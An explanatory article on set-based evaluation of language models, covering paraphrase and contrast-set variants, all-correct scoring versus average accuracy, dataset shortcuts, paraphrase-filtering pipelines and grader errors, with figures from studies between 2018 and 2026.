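# Set-based evaluation: scoring a test input together with its altered versions

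## Why one wording of a test question is not enough

Set-based evaluation gives a language model a single score for a test question and several altered versions of it. Under the strictest common rule, the model gets the point only if it answers every version correctly. The practice responds to a weakness in ordinary tests, which present each question once, in one wording.

Ordinary testing uses a benchmark, a fixed collection of test inputs that each come with a *gold answer*, the answer that the benchmark counts as right. Researchers run the model on every input and report its *accuracy*, the share of inputs on which its answer matches the gold answer. Set-based evaluation keeps the benchmark and adds to it. An input as it stands in the benchmark is the *original*, an altered version of it is a *variant*, and the original together with all its variants forms a *set*. (Some papers write group,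 bundle or cluster.) One everyday question shows the parts:

| Version | Question | Gold answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | How many days are there in a leap year? | 366 |
| Variant with typing errors | how many days are ther in a leap yaer | 366 |
| Paraphrase | A leap year lasts how many days? | 366 |
| Variant with a new answer | How many days are there in a common year? | 365 |

Suppose a model answers 366 all four times. Its accuracy is 100% on the original alone and 75% on the four inputs together, but a system that had only associated the words "days" and "year" with the number 366 would give the same four answers. The model gets no credit for this set under the *all-correct score*, which is the share of sets in which a model answers every version correctly.

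### Two faults that a single wording hides

A model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another that means the same. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, give a clear case from Llama2-chat, an older 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model received a passage on differentiable functions and was asked, yes or no, whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no. The model answered yes to the original question, which was all in lower case, to a version with an initial capital and a question mark, and to two paraphrases. It answered no to a version with an initial capital but no question mark, and to one in block capitals. The model always chose its most probable output, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Two right answers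 out of six are hard to describe as either knowing the fact or not knowing it. A benchmark with only one of the six wordings would have marked the model right or wrong without revealing this inconsistency.

The other fault is harder to notice because it can leave accuracy high. A *shortcut* is a surface cue that predicts the gold answer in the test data but has little to do with the task. Shortcuts are well documented in SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Each SNLI item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the system must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). Crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

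People who write thousands of examples for a dataset fall into habits. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in SNLI's contradiction examples but almost never in its entailment examples, whether in the training or the test data. "Sleeping" contradicts any caption in which somebody is doing something, and "cat" probably turns up so often because many of the captioned photos showed dogs.

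Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well a system can score using only cues of this kind. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It never had access to the premises, which the task requires, but it still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The researchers then split the test into an easy part, which fastText got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three inference models from that period that they retrained, scored 86.5% on the whole test, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. So DIIN had learned something beyond the cues fastText used, but considerably less than one would conclude from its overall score.

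An ordinary test set does not reveal this, because it comes from the same workers with the same habits as the training data. Removing the easy items does not help much either. Gururangan and colleagues note that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then mostly marks the other two labels, which gives the dataset a new cue.

The faults a set can expose depend on how its variants differ. For example, the premise "A man is running a marathon" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is sleeping", while the premise "A man is snoring on a sofa" entails it. A system that relies only on the word "sleeping" gives both pairs the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Paraphrases could miss this fault, because they could all keep the word "sleeping" and the system could label every one correctly for the wrong reason.

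### Why a second test does not settle the matter

One remedy is to collect the variants into a separate test and report a second accuracy beside the first. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Back to Square One* that most studies that altered test inputs did roughly this, reporting the results on the new inputs separately, with no reference to the originals. An example with two questions, A and B, and two imaginary models shows what information this leaves out.

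| | Original A | Variant of A | Original B | Variant of B | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on variants | All-correct score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two models have the same average on both tests, but rewording affects only Model 1's answers. Model 2 can answer A and cannot answer B in either wording. Model 1 answers each question correctly in only one wording. Rewording makes it get A wrong and B right, so its average stays the same. Averaging each test separately drops the link between each variant and its original, so the averages can't distinguish the two models and wrongly suggest that rewording affects neither.

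Such cancelling happens with real models. For each question, Ackerman and colleagues measured the difference between a model's success rate on the variants and its result on the original, using Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They averaged these changes once with their signs and once without. For Granite-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter IBM model, accuracy on a dataset of possibly abusive statements fell only from 0.71 to 0.67. The signed average was −0.04 and the unsigned average was 0.18. Losses therefore contributed 0.11 to the unsigned average and gains 0.07, so most of the movement cancels out in the signed average. More recent models behave similarly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 13 of them, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, average accuracy typically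 moved by 0 to 5 points under paraphrase, while up to 47% of sets held conflicting answers.

A test question is meant to measure whether a model can work out an answer, such as how long a leap year is. Each wording of the question gives one measurement of that ability. People phrase the same request in different ways, so if the model's results vary with the wording, that variation is a fact about the model that testing only one wording would hide.

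This justifies taking several readings, but it does not by itself justify giving a group of related inputs its worst score, since the owner of a jittery scale would average the readings. Elazar and colleagues offer further reasons for using the worst score. Success on the whole group is better evidence of understanding, a guess or a crude rule is less likely to succeed on several versions than on one, and a failure on one version casts doubt on the successes on the others. The last reason seems the strongest, but its force depends on how the input was altered. If a model says that a common year has 366 days, its correct answer of 366 for a leap year looks like an accident. A model that fails when "year" is misspelled as "yaer" may simply have misread the word, which casts little doubt on its right answer to the clean question.

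### The case for the average

However, users send one wording at a time. If each person asks once, the share who get a right answer equals the model's average accuracy over the wordings people actually send. Model 1 and Model 2 would then give right answers to the same number of users if the four inputs were equally common. A score of zero for a model that handles nine wordings out of ten would misrepresent the results that almost all of its users get.

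Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argue in *State of What Art?* that the score should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. They study task instructions, the fixed text into which a developer inserts each question, and are certain that one wording is not enough. In one example, the model Nous-Hermes had to create a word without a given letter. It succeeded 4% of the time when the instruction ended in a full stop and 65% of the time when it ended in a colon. Yet the scores they recommend are mostly lenient, and none requires success on every wording. For a general-purpose model, they recommend that developers report the model's average score over many instructions. A firm building one application will fix the instruction, so they recommend that it compare models using each model's best instruction. For a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, they propose multiplying a model's best result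 by a factor that shrinks as its average falls further below that result.

The literature may overstate how sensitive models are to altered prompts, because some of that sensitivity may come from restrictive answer formats. The main experiments in *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) limit models to a single token (a word or part of one). When models could answer in free form, the effects of altered prompts became smaller and mostly non-significant. But the study assesses reliability by comparing accuracy on the baseline prompt with accuracy on each altered prompt, which doesn't detect errors that offset each other. Faghih and colleagues also used free-form answers, and they found plenty of conflicting answers within the sets.

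The case for the average mainly concerns which number to report. Sets are still needed, because estimating the average over wordings also takes several wordings of each question. Reporting the average also does little to address shortcuts. Users do not share the habits of SNLI's crowd workers, so a model's average on the test data may not resemble its average in use. Some uses also depend on agreement between answers. Inconsistent answers are tolerable for someone who wants a film recommendation, but if two nurses ask about the same dose in different words and get different answers, they have a problem that an average does not describe.

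### Minimal pairs and Winograd sentences

Testing with near-identical inputs is older than language models. Linguists use *minimal pairs*, two expressions that differ in a single element, to isolate what that element does. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, which shows that English speakers treat the two vowels as distinct sounds. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models with 67,000 sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Length and word choice also affect a sentence's probability, so the two sentences in a pair are kept nearly the same in both. GPT-2, the best of four models, chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. Each pair yields only one comparison, though, so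 there are no separate answers to combine.

Each question in the Winograd Schema Challenge has two wordings with different answers. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. He modelled it on a sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Only that word changes, so a trick that ignores it picks the same noun both times and fails on one of the sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), explains that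 a rule such as "choose the most recent noun" therefore works exactly half the time.

The designers nevertheless gave contestants only one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. Over many pairs, this limits a crude trick to a score of about 50%, but it doesn't show whether a system would have changed its answer on the other sentence in any particular pair. By November 2019, a system had reached 90.1% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's designers, concluded that solving such sentences is not a surrogate for common-sense reasoning.

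Elazar and colleagues rescored the challenge by pairs. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model further trained on a large collection of similar sentences, got 89.71% of single sentences right, and both sentences right in 79.41% of pairs. Some drop was expected, because random guessing also falls, from 50% to 25%. But the model missed 10.29% of sentences and 20.59% of pairs, which is twice the share. If both figures cover the same pairs, every missed pair must contain exactly one error. Since both sentences offer the same two nouns and have opposite correct answers, one error means that the model chose the same noun twice and failed to respond to the one word that should have changed its answer.

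Pairing does not stop every shortcut. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model still got 40.35% of pairs right, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The special word itself can hint at the answer in both sentences. Gardner and colleagues extended the design from pronouns to ten existing datasets, and they name Levesque's work as a forerunner.

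## Making variants that keep the question the same

In a Winograd pair, changing one word changes the answer. Researchers also build sets by altering how a question looks while keeping what it asks, so a model that can answer the original should be able to answer every version. When an answer to one version is marked wrong, the alteration may have confused the model. But whoever wrote the variant may also have changed the question by accident, or the *grader*, the rule or program that decides whether an answer counts as right, may have misread a correct answer. Under all-correct scoring, a single mistake of either kind is enough to fail the whole set.

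### What each kind of variant leaves alone

The smallest edits change spelling, capitals or punctuation and should leave every word recognisable. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for altering test inputs, turns "beautiful" into "beautifull" and "The professor" into "The pRoFeSsOr". Whether such an edit is harmless depends on the task. Named-entity recognition means picking out the names of people, places and products, and in English a capital letter is evidence of a name. BERT, GPT-2, T5 and Llama 3.1 all did significantly worse on this task after changes to capitals, but the same changes made almost no difference when the four models classified film reviews as positive or negative.

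A paraphrase changes the words or sentence structure and should keep the meaning, as when "Billy beat Tommy" becomes "Tommy was beaten by Billy". Not everyone requires the meaning to stay exactly the same. In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) collected 117 ways of altering text from researchers and deliberately accepted near-paraphrases. Contributors could tag a change as "possible-meaning-alteration". One program with that tag replaces amounts of money, which is probably fine if the model has to name the topic of a news story but makes the variant unusable if the model has to add up the amounts.

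Format variants keep the question unchanged and alter the rest of the *prompt*, the full text that the model receives. They may reword the instruction, move it, or ask for the answer in another form. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) does this for models that judge other texts. One of its instructions is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Its partner is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The statement that follows is identical in both prompts. This makes checking much easier, because a researcher has to compare only the instructions, and *JudgeSense* has just 20 instruction templates for its 880 items.

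Multiple-choice questions allow another kind of variant, which keeps the question and the correct option and changes the options around it. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, chose this method because they wanted to avoid the errors that rewording can introduce. For a question with *A* options, they produce 2 + 6(*A* − 1) versions, apparently counting the original as one of them. With four options that makes 20. If the question is which city is the capital of Australia, the versions look like this:

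| Options offered | Example | Number of versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | 1 |
| All four, shuffled | Perth, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 1 |
| "None of the above" in place of one wrong option | Canberra, None of the above, Melbourne, Perth | 3, and 3 more shuffled |
| The correct option and one wrong one | Canberra, Sydney | 3, and 3 more shuffled |
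| The correct option, one wrong one and "None of the above" | Canberra, Sydney, None of the above | 3, and 3 more shuffled |

Shuffling the options or removing wrong ones leaves Canberra as the correct answer but may change its letter, so the answer key has to be updated to match. Removing options also makes the question easier, because random guessing succeeds 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. On MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions, BioMistral 7B averaged 58% over all 26 versions of each question but only 43% over the ten that kept five options. For GPT-4o, the two averages were 90% and 86%. Shuffling can also move "None of the above" to the top of the list, where it no longer makes sense.

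Re-parameterised variants suit mathematics best. They keep the method of solution but change the numbers or names, so the gold answer often changes too. For example, the answer to "A farmer packs 24 eggs into boxes of 6. How many boxes does she need?" is 4, but with 35 eggs and boxes of 5 it is 7. A program can produce thousands of these variants from one template by dividing the first number by the second. But with 26 eggs and boxes of 6, the program gets 4⅓, while the farmer needs 5 boxes. The template must either round up or use only numbers that divide evenly. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder. Packing 8,772 eggs into boxes of 68 requires the same method as the original, but a model that fails may have made an arithmetic error rather than misunderstood the problem.

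All of these differ from answer-changing variants, whose authors choose a small edit precisely because it makes a different answer correct.

### One paraphrase pipeline, step by step

Each new paraphrase may change the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues, who found that 13 models often gave conflicting answers to the same question, used a pipeline with several filters to keep out paraphrases that changed the meaning.

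First, GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, rewrites the original question. It is instructed to change the wording and structure but keep the meaning, intent and sentiment. Each request also includes a hint to vary the paraphrases. Some hints are about structure, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice, and others specify a tone, such as formal, casual or polite.

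The next step removes paraphrases that are too close to the original. The program counts the words that the two texts share, regardless of order, and divides by the number of words in the shorter text. It keeps the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8. For example, "How many days are there in a leap year?" and "A leap year lasts how many days?" share six words, and the shorter question has seven, so the overlap is 0.86 and the paraphrase fails. "What is the number of days in a leap year?" shares five words with the nine-word original, so the overlap is 0.56 and it passes. The filter thus favours paraphrases that use new words over those that rearrange the original ones. New words are the most likely source of changes in meaning, so the remaining checks have more errors to catch.

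GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether the original and the paraphrase have the same intent and meaning, with no constraint added or removed. It must reply YES or NO. The instructions clarify the criterion with further questions, such as whether the two could replace each other in the same context.

Paraphrases that pass go to a different kind of model, trained to recognise entailment. It must give a score of at least 0.75 both for the original entailing the paraphrase and for the paraphrase entailing the original. Both directions are needed because "Tom bought a red car" entails "Tom bought a car", but the second sentence does not entail the first, since it leaves out the colour. Questions fit this scheme less neatly than statements because a question is neither true nor false.

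Finally, five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions from the four source benchmarks to decide whether both questions asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on 96.9% from SimpleQA, which tests short facts. Agreement was lower for mathematics, at 94.6% for the competition problems of MATH-500 and 92.4% for the school word problems of GSM8K. This may be because word problems contain more details that a paraphrase can lose.

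These are good rates for model-written text. Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make their edits without comparable filters, then asked crowd workers whether each edit was of the requested kind and still read sensibly. The workers accepted 93% of the rewrites into casual English, 76% of the changes from active to passive and only 50% of the changes to how a word is formed, such as "killed" to "assassinated".

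The pipeline still relies heavily on GPT-4.1-mini, which writes and judges the paraphrases and is also one of the 13 models under test. There is some evidence that this overlap can affect scores. In the *FLUKE* experiments, GPT-4o's scores on named-entity recognition often rose after edits GPT-4o itself had made, while other models showed no such pattern. Otmakhova and colleagues think that names stood out more clearly after GPT-4o rewrote the text around them.

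### How small error rates add up

An error rate of a few per cent per variant is usually tolerable for mean accuracy, but it lowers an all-correct score much more. Suppose a set contains an original input and four variants, and each variant has a 3% chance of an altered meaning. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four variants are sound is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, so 11.5% of sets contain at least one bad variant. When an altered meaning changes the right answer, a perfect model's answer no longer matches the old gold answer, and the model fails the whole set. If every altered meaning changes the right answer, the perfect model's all-correct score is 88.5%. Its mean accuracy is 97.6%, because each bad variant affects only one of the set's five answers.

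If errors are independent, the share of sets with at least one bad variant is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ, where *k* is the number of variants and *e* is the error rate. At a 3% error rate, that is 22% of sets with eight variants and 46% with twenty. Fewer sets are affected when errors cluster. For example, an ambiguous original may make all of its paraphrases bad, and if errors always occurred together like this, only 3% of sets would have a bad variant.

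For GSM8K, the annotators disagreed with the pipeline on 7.6% of pairs, and each question had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If the errors were independent, about 49% of the sets would contain a paraphrase that a human would dispute. But GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers on only 15% of the sets, so fewer than half of them can be useless. Either the disputed paraphrases are concentrated in fewer sets, or most of them differ from the original in a way that doesn't change the answer.

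Some of them do seem to matter, though. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as an additional judge and kept only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. They then compared each model's answer to the original with its most common answer across the set. The share of questions on which the two differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. That seems right for the overall pattern, but the stricter filter removed about half of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent instability. Faults in the test may therefore account for a larger share of the remaining failures in better models.

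Faghih and colleagues also describe their measurements as lower bounds on how much wording matters, since real users' wording varies more than a filtered set of paraphrases. That holds only if the paraphrases keep the question the same, because those that change it push the measured instability up.

Format variants carry a different risk, because one faulty template affects every item that uses it. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly for this reason. One of its fact-checking templates had swapped the meaning of the two answers, so a judge that reached the same verdict twice appeared to contradict itself. The error raised every judge's measured disagreement, so comparing judges would not have exposed it. The new version includes an automatic audit that checks that both instructions in a pair accept the same answers, that no answer stands for opposite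 conclusions, that the vocabulary belongs to the task, and that the two wordings are not near-duplicates. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks does not prove that two instructions ask for the same judgement, so someone still has to read them.

### When the grader is at fault

Even a perfect variant can produce a false failure if the grader can't read the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee report a case of this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026). They tested small models with public weights, using five prompts per question. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, four of the prompts led the models to answer straight away. The fifth told them to think step by step and put the letter of the answer on the last line.

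The grader first checked whether the response began with a valid letter. If it didn't, the grader searched for a line consisting of a single letter, and if there was none, it used the first character anyway. A model that reasons before answering tends to begin with a word like "The" or "Looking" and to put its final letter inside a sentence, so the grader did not find the letter and marked the answer wrong. All five main models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

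Karmakar and Chatterjee then fixed the grading of the same responses in two ways. The first method used a program to search each response for phrases such as "the correct answer is" followed by a letter. The second added "Final answer:" to the end of each response and had the model continue with one letter from A to D.

| Model | Average on the other four prompts | Step-by-step prompt, original grader | Step-by-step prompt, text search | Step-by-step prompt, forced letter |
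| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The text search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average. The forced letter recovered 102.7%, so the models did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning than on the other prompts. A grading error therefore caused almost the whole collapse. Qwen-2.5-7B sometimes repeated a letter until it ran out of space, and the text search then picked up the wrong letter.

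An error like this ruins a set score, because a model's all-correct score can't exceed its lowest accuracy on any one version. With the original grader, Qwen-2.5-7B could have got at most 10.4% of its five-prompt sets right, regardless of its ability. Averaging over the five prompts would have hidden most of the error's effect.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the wider literature comes from grading. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates. The usual automatic method for grading multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded written answers instead, the standard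 deviation was half a point. On competition mathematics, a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent expressions was about as stable as the model grader.

This is strong evidence that average accuracy moves much less than people had thought. It is weaker evidence about individual questions, because gains on some can cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each question asked under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2-9B for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. On 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues regard as notably high. On the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and that share rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Better grading removes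 much of the apparent inconsistency, but not all of it.

### Records to keep

Researchers can find and repair such faults later only if they kept records of both the responses and the variants. Karmakar and Chatterjee could regrade their responses because they had stored the full text.

An original and its variants should share an identifier, because computing a set score requires knowing which variants belong to which original. Bellibatlu and colleagues also record the source dataset and the original's place in it, so anyone can trace an item back. Their withdrawn version had 75 items written directly into the program code, although the description said they came from existing benchmarks.

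The record should also name the kind of change, because a single set score does not show whether a model failed because of a typing error or because the options were shuffled, which are different problems.

Some variants are identical to the original. Putting a question into lower case changes nothing if it was already in lower case, and randomly shuffling two options leaves them in the same order half the time. These copies make a set look larger without testing anything new, so they need a label, but they should not always be deleted. Bellibatlu and colleagues send each prompt twice on purpose, because a judge that gives different verdicts on identical text would otherwise seem sensitive to wording.

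Rejected variants are worth keeping too, along with the reason for each rejection. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a further judge, the average number of paraphrases per GSM8K question fell from 8.44 to 7.30. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role instead, it fell to 4.37. Either GPT-5.4-mini is too strict or GPT-5 is too lenient, and finding out which requires checking the rejected paraphrases.

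## Contrast sets, whose variants change the right answer

Most of the variants described so far keep the same right answer, so a model can pass them by sticking to one answer. That usually fails on a *contrast set*, which groups an original with slightly edited variants, because the edits typically change the right answer.

One example comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. One passage covers the career of Deion Sanders, an American football player who also played professional baseball, including in the 1992 World Series. The original question is whether Sanders ever won a World Series, and the gold answer is no. The variant is whether he ever played in one, and the gold answer is yes. Both questions involve the same passage, man and competition, so a model that relies only on these gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

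### The line between one answer and another

Gardner and colleagues, who introduced contrast sets in 2020, explain the idea with a two-dimensional picture. Every possible input is a point on a map, coloured according to its right answer, and the border between two colours may have many bends. A benchmark samples only some of the points, and its writers' habits leave whole regions empty. If most of the bends lie in those regions, a straight line can separate the sampled colours almost perfectly. A model that has learned the straight line does well on the test because the test has the same gaps.

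Language varies too much for anyone to solve the problem by filling in every empty region, so a contrast set fills in only a small area around one test input. Its writers add points close to that input, some of them across the true decision boundary. If the model's boundary is wrong in that area, the model gets some of these points wrong.

Let *x* be the original input, let *d* measure the distance between two inputs, and let *ε* be a small number. The *local decision boundary* around *x* consists of all inputs *x′* for which *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, each paired with its right answer *y′*. The name is a little misleading, since the collection includes points on both sides of the border as well as the border itself. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, typically chosen so that *y′* differs from the right answer to *x*. A model is consistent on the set if it gets every element right,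 which is the all-correct rule.

The variants in a contrast set typically change the right answer, but there can be exceptions. MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news stories, includes the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. Another variant only moves the clause about being picked to the front of the sentence, which leaves the order of events unchanged.

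The edits have to be small so that the dataset's accidental cues stay in place. In NLVR2, a model must decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One edit changes "The left image contains twice the number of dogs as the right image" to "three times the number". With four dogs on the left and two on the right, the first sentence is true and the second is false. If the words "left image" tended to appear in true sentences in the training data, a model that relies on that cue will wrongly call the variant true.

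The picture also shows that a model can get every point in a set right while its line is wrong somewhere between them, because a set holds only a handful of the many points in the circle. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure shows that the model's line is wrong near that input, provided that the gold answers are sound, but a success does not show that the line is right. A model's all-correct score is therefore an upper bound on how well its line follows the true one.

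### Writing the variants by hand

There is no agreed measure of distance between two texts, so Gardner and colleagues leave *d* to expert judgement. They recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets themselves, since they know best which abilities it should test and would find it hard to pass all of that knowledge on to crowd workers. The creators first list the phenomena that matter for their task, then draw originals from the test set and edit each one using the list as a guide.

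DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting and arithmetic on the numbers in a passage, had three kinds of edit. Some added a reasoning step. Others reversed part of the question, such as by changing "shortest" to "longest". The rest changed the order of events, because crowd workers who asked which of two events came first had usually followed the order of the passage, and a model could exploit that pattern.

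For most of the ten datasets in the study, a variant took one to three minutes to write, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Sentences for grammatical analysis took 10 to 15 minutes each because the annotator had to find a sentence that could be altered in the right way, think of a natural replacement and then redo the grammatical labels.

Writers make the edits without testing them on a model. If they can see a model's answers, they tend to drift towards edits that fool that particular model, and the finished set then measures its quirks. Gardner and colleagues do let writers try a few edits on a model at the start, to find out which phenomena are worth spending time on, as long as this trial stays separate from writing the set.

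Researchers who write variants years after a dataset's release already know what current models get wrong, and this can influence their edits even if they don't use a model while writing. Gardner and colleagues therefore prefer that contrast sets be published together with new datasets, so that the datasets' creators state in advance what would satisfy them. Their own ten contrast sets all came after the original datasets, so the same concern applies to them.

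Contrast sets are easy to confuse with *adversarial examples*, which are nearly their opposite. An attacker might replace words in a favourable film review with synonyms until a model labels the review unfavourable, even though it is still favourable. A contrast set changes the right answer and tests whether the model's answer changes with it. An attacker who keeps trying can make almost any model fail, so the failure rate on adversarial examples depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the model. Contrast variants are not chosen for having fooled the model under test, so the failure rate on them is a better measure of the model.

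### Ten datasets in 2020

For each of the ten datasets, Gardner and colleagues took a model that was at or near the best at the time, trained it on the ordinary training data and tested it on the originals and their variants. The datasets averaged between one and five variants per original, and in five of them every original had exactly one.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Originals | Variants | All-correct score |
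| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Numerical questions about a passage | MTMSN | 79.9 (F1) | 54.2 (F1) | 39.0 |
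| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Quoref | Questions that turn on what a pronoun refers to | XLNet-QA | 70.5 (F1) | 55.4 (F1) | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Dependency parsing | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | Biaffine parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
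| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the gold answer. For the all-correct score on DROP and Quoref, the researchers counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.8. The rows differ in set size, kind of model and kind of edit, so the table can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty.

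The dependency parsing results show most clearly what a model was doing. A dependency parser works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase that starts with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". There were 150 such pairs, and the percentages correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct variants and 26 pairs with both correct. The parser therefore got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs and neither right in 10. It got both right in 17.3% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from choosing at random between the two candidate words. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser had a fixed preference for attaching "with" to either "demanded" or "talks", and almost never changed its choice based on the words that followed.

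The same parser scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, the standard test for English. Part of the gap arises because the researchers looked for ambiguous sentences. On unaltered text, the parser got about 79% of all prepositions right on the same measure, compared with 64.7% of the selected ones. The selected originals were therefore harder than average, but that does not explain why the parser, when it got one version of a sentence right, so rarely got another right too.

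BERT's failures on IMDb resemble RoBERTa-large's on the Winograd pairs. Judging by the figures, BERT got both reviews wrong in almost no pairs, so in nearly all of the 22% of pairs it failed, it gave a favourable and an unfavourable review the same label.

Models could also do worse on variants because the variants are harder or contain errors. To check this, the researchers tested themselves on four datasets, using at least 100 originals with one variant each. No researcher answered examples they had written.

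| Dataset | People on originals | People on variants | Fall for people | Fall for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

Gardner and colleagues take this as evidence that the variants are not simply harder. That seems right for IMDb and ROPES but is less convincing for Quoref, where people lost almost half as many points as the model did and the edits included extra reasoning steps and less familiar names. With samples this small, differences of a few points in either direction could also be chance.

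DROP had the largest fall, 25.7 points, and no human control. Added difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause, although some edits deliberately made the question longer. When the researchers sorted 100 DROP variants by type, the model did best on those with added steps, which looked hardest, scoring 67.5 F1. It scored 53.2 on reversed questions and 47.3 on those with events in a new order, though neither type needs more reasoning than the originals.

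All of these models date from 2020 or earlier. Published all-correct scores on the ten collections are hard to find for models from 2025 or 2026. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a suite of tests based on the EU's AI Act, still includes the BoolQ and IMDb sets but reports only ordinary accuracy. Its BoolQ test is also flawed, because the prompt contains the passage, the original question, its correct answer and then the modified question, whose answer is always the opposite. A model could get every item right by reversing the answer in the prompt, without reading the passage.

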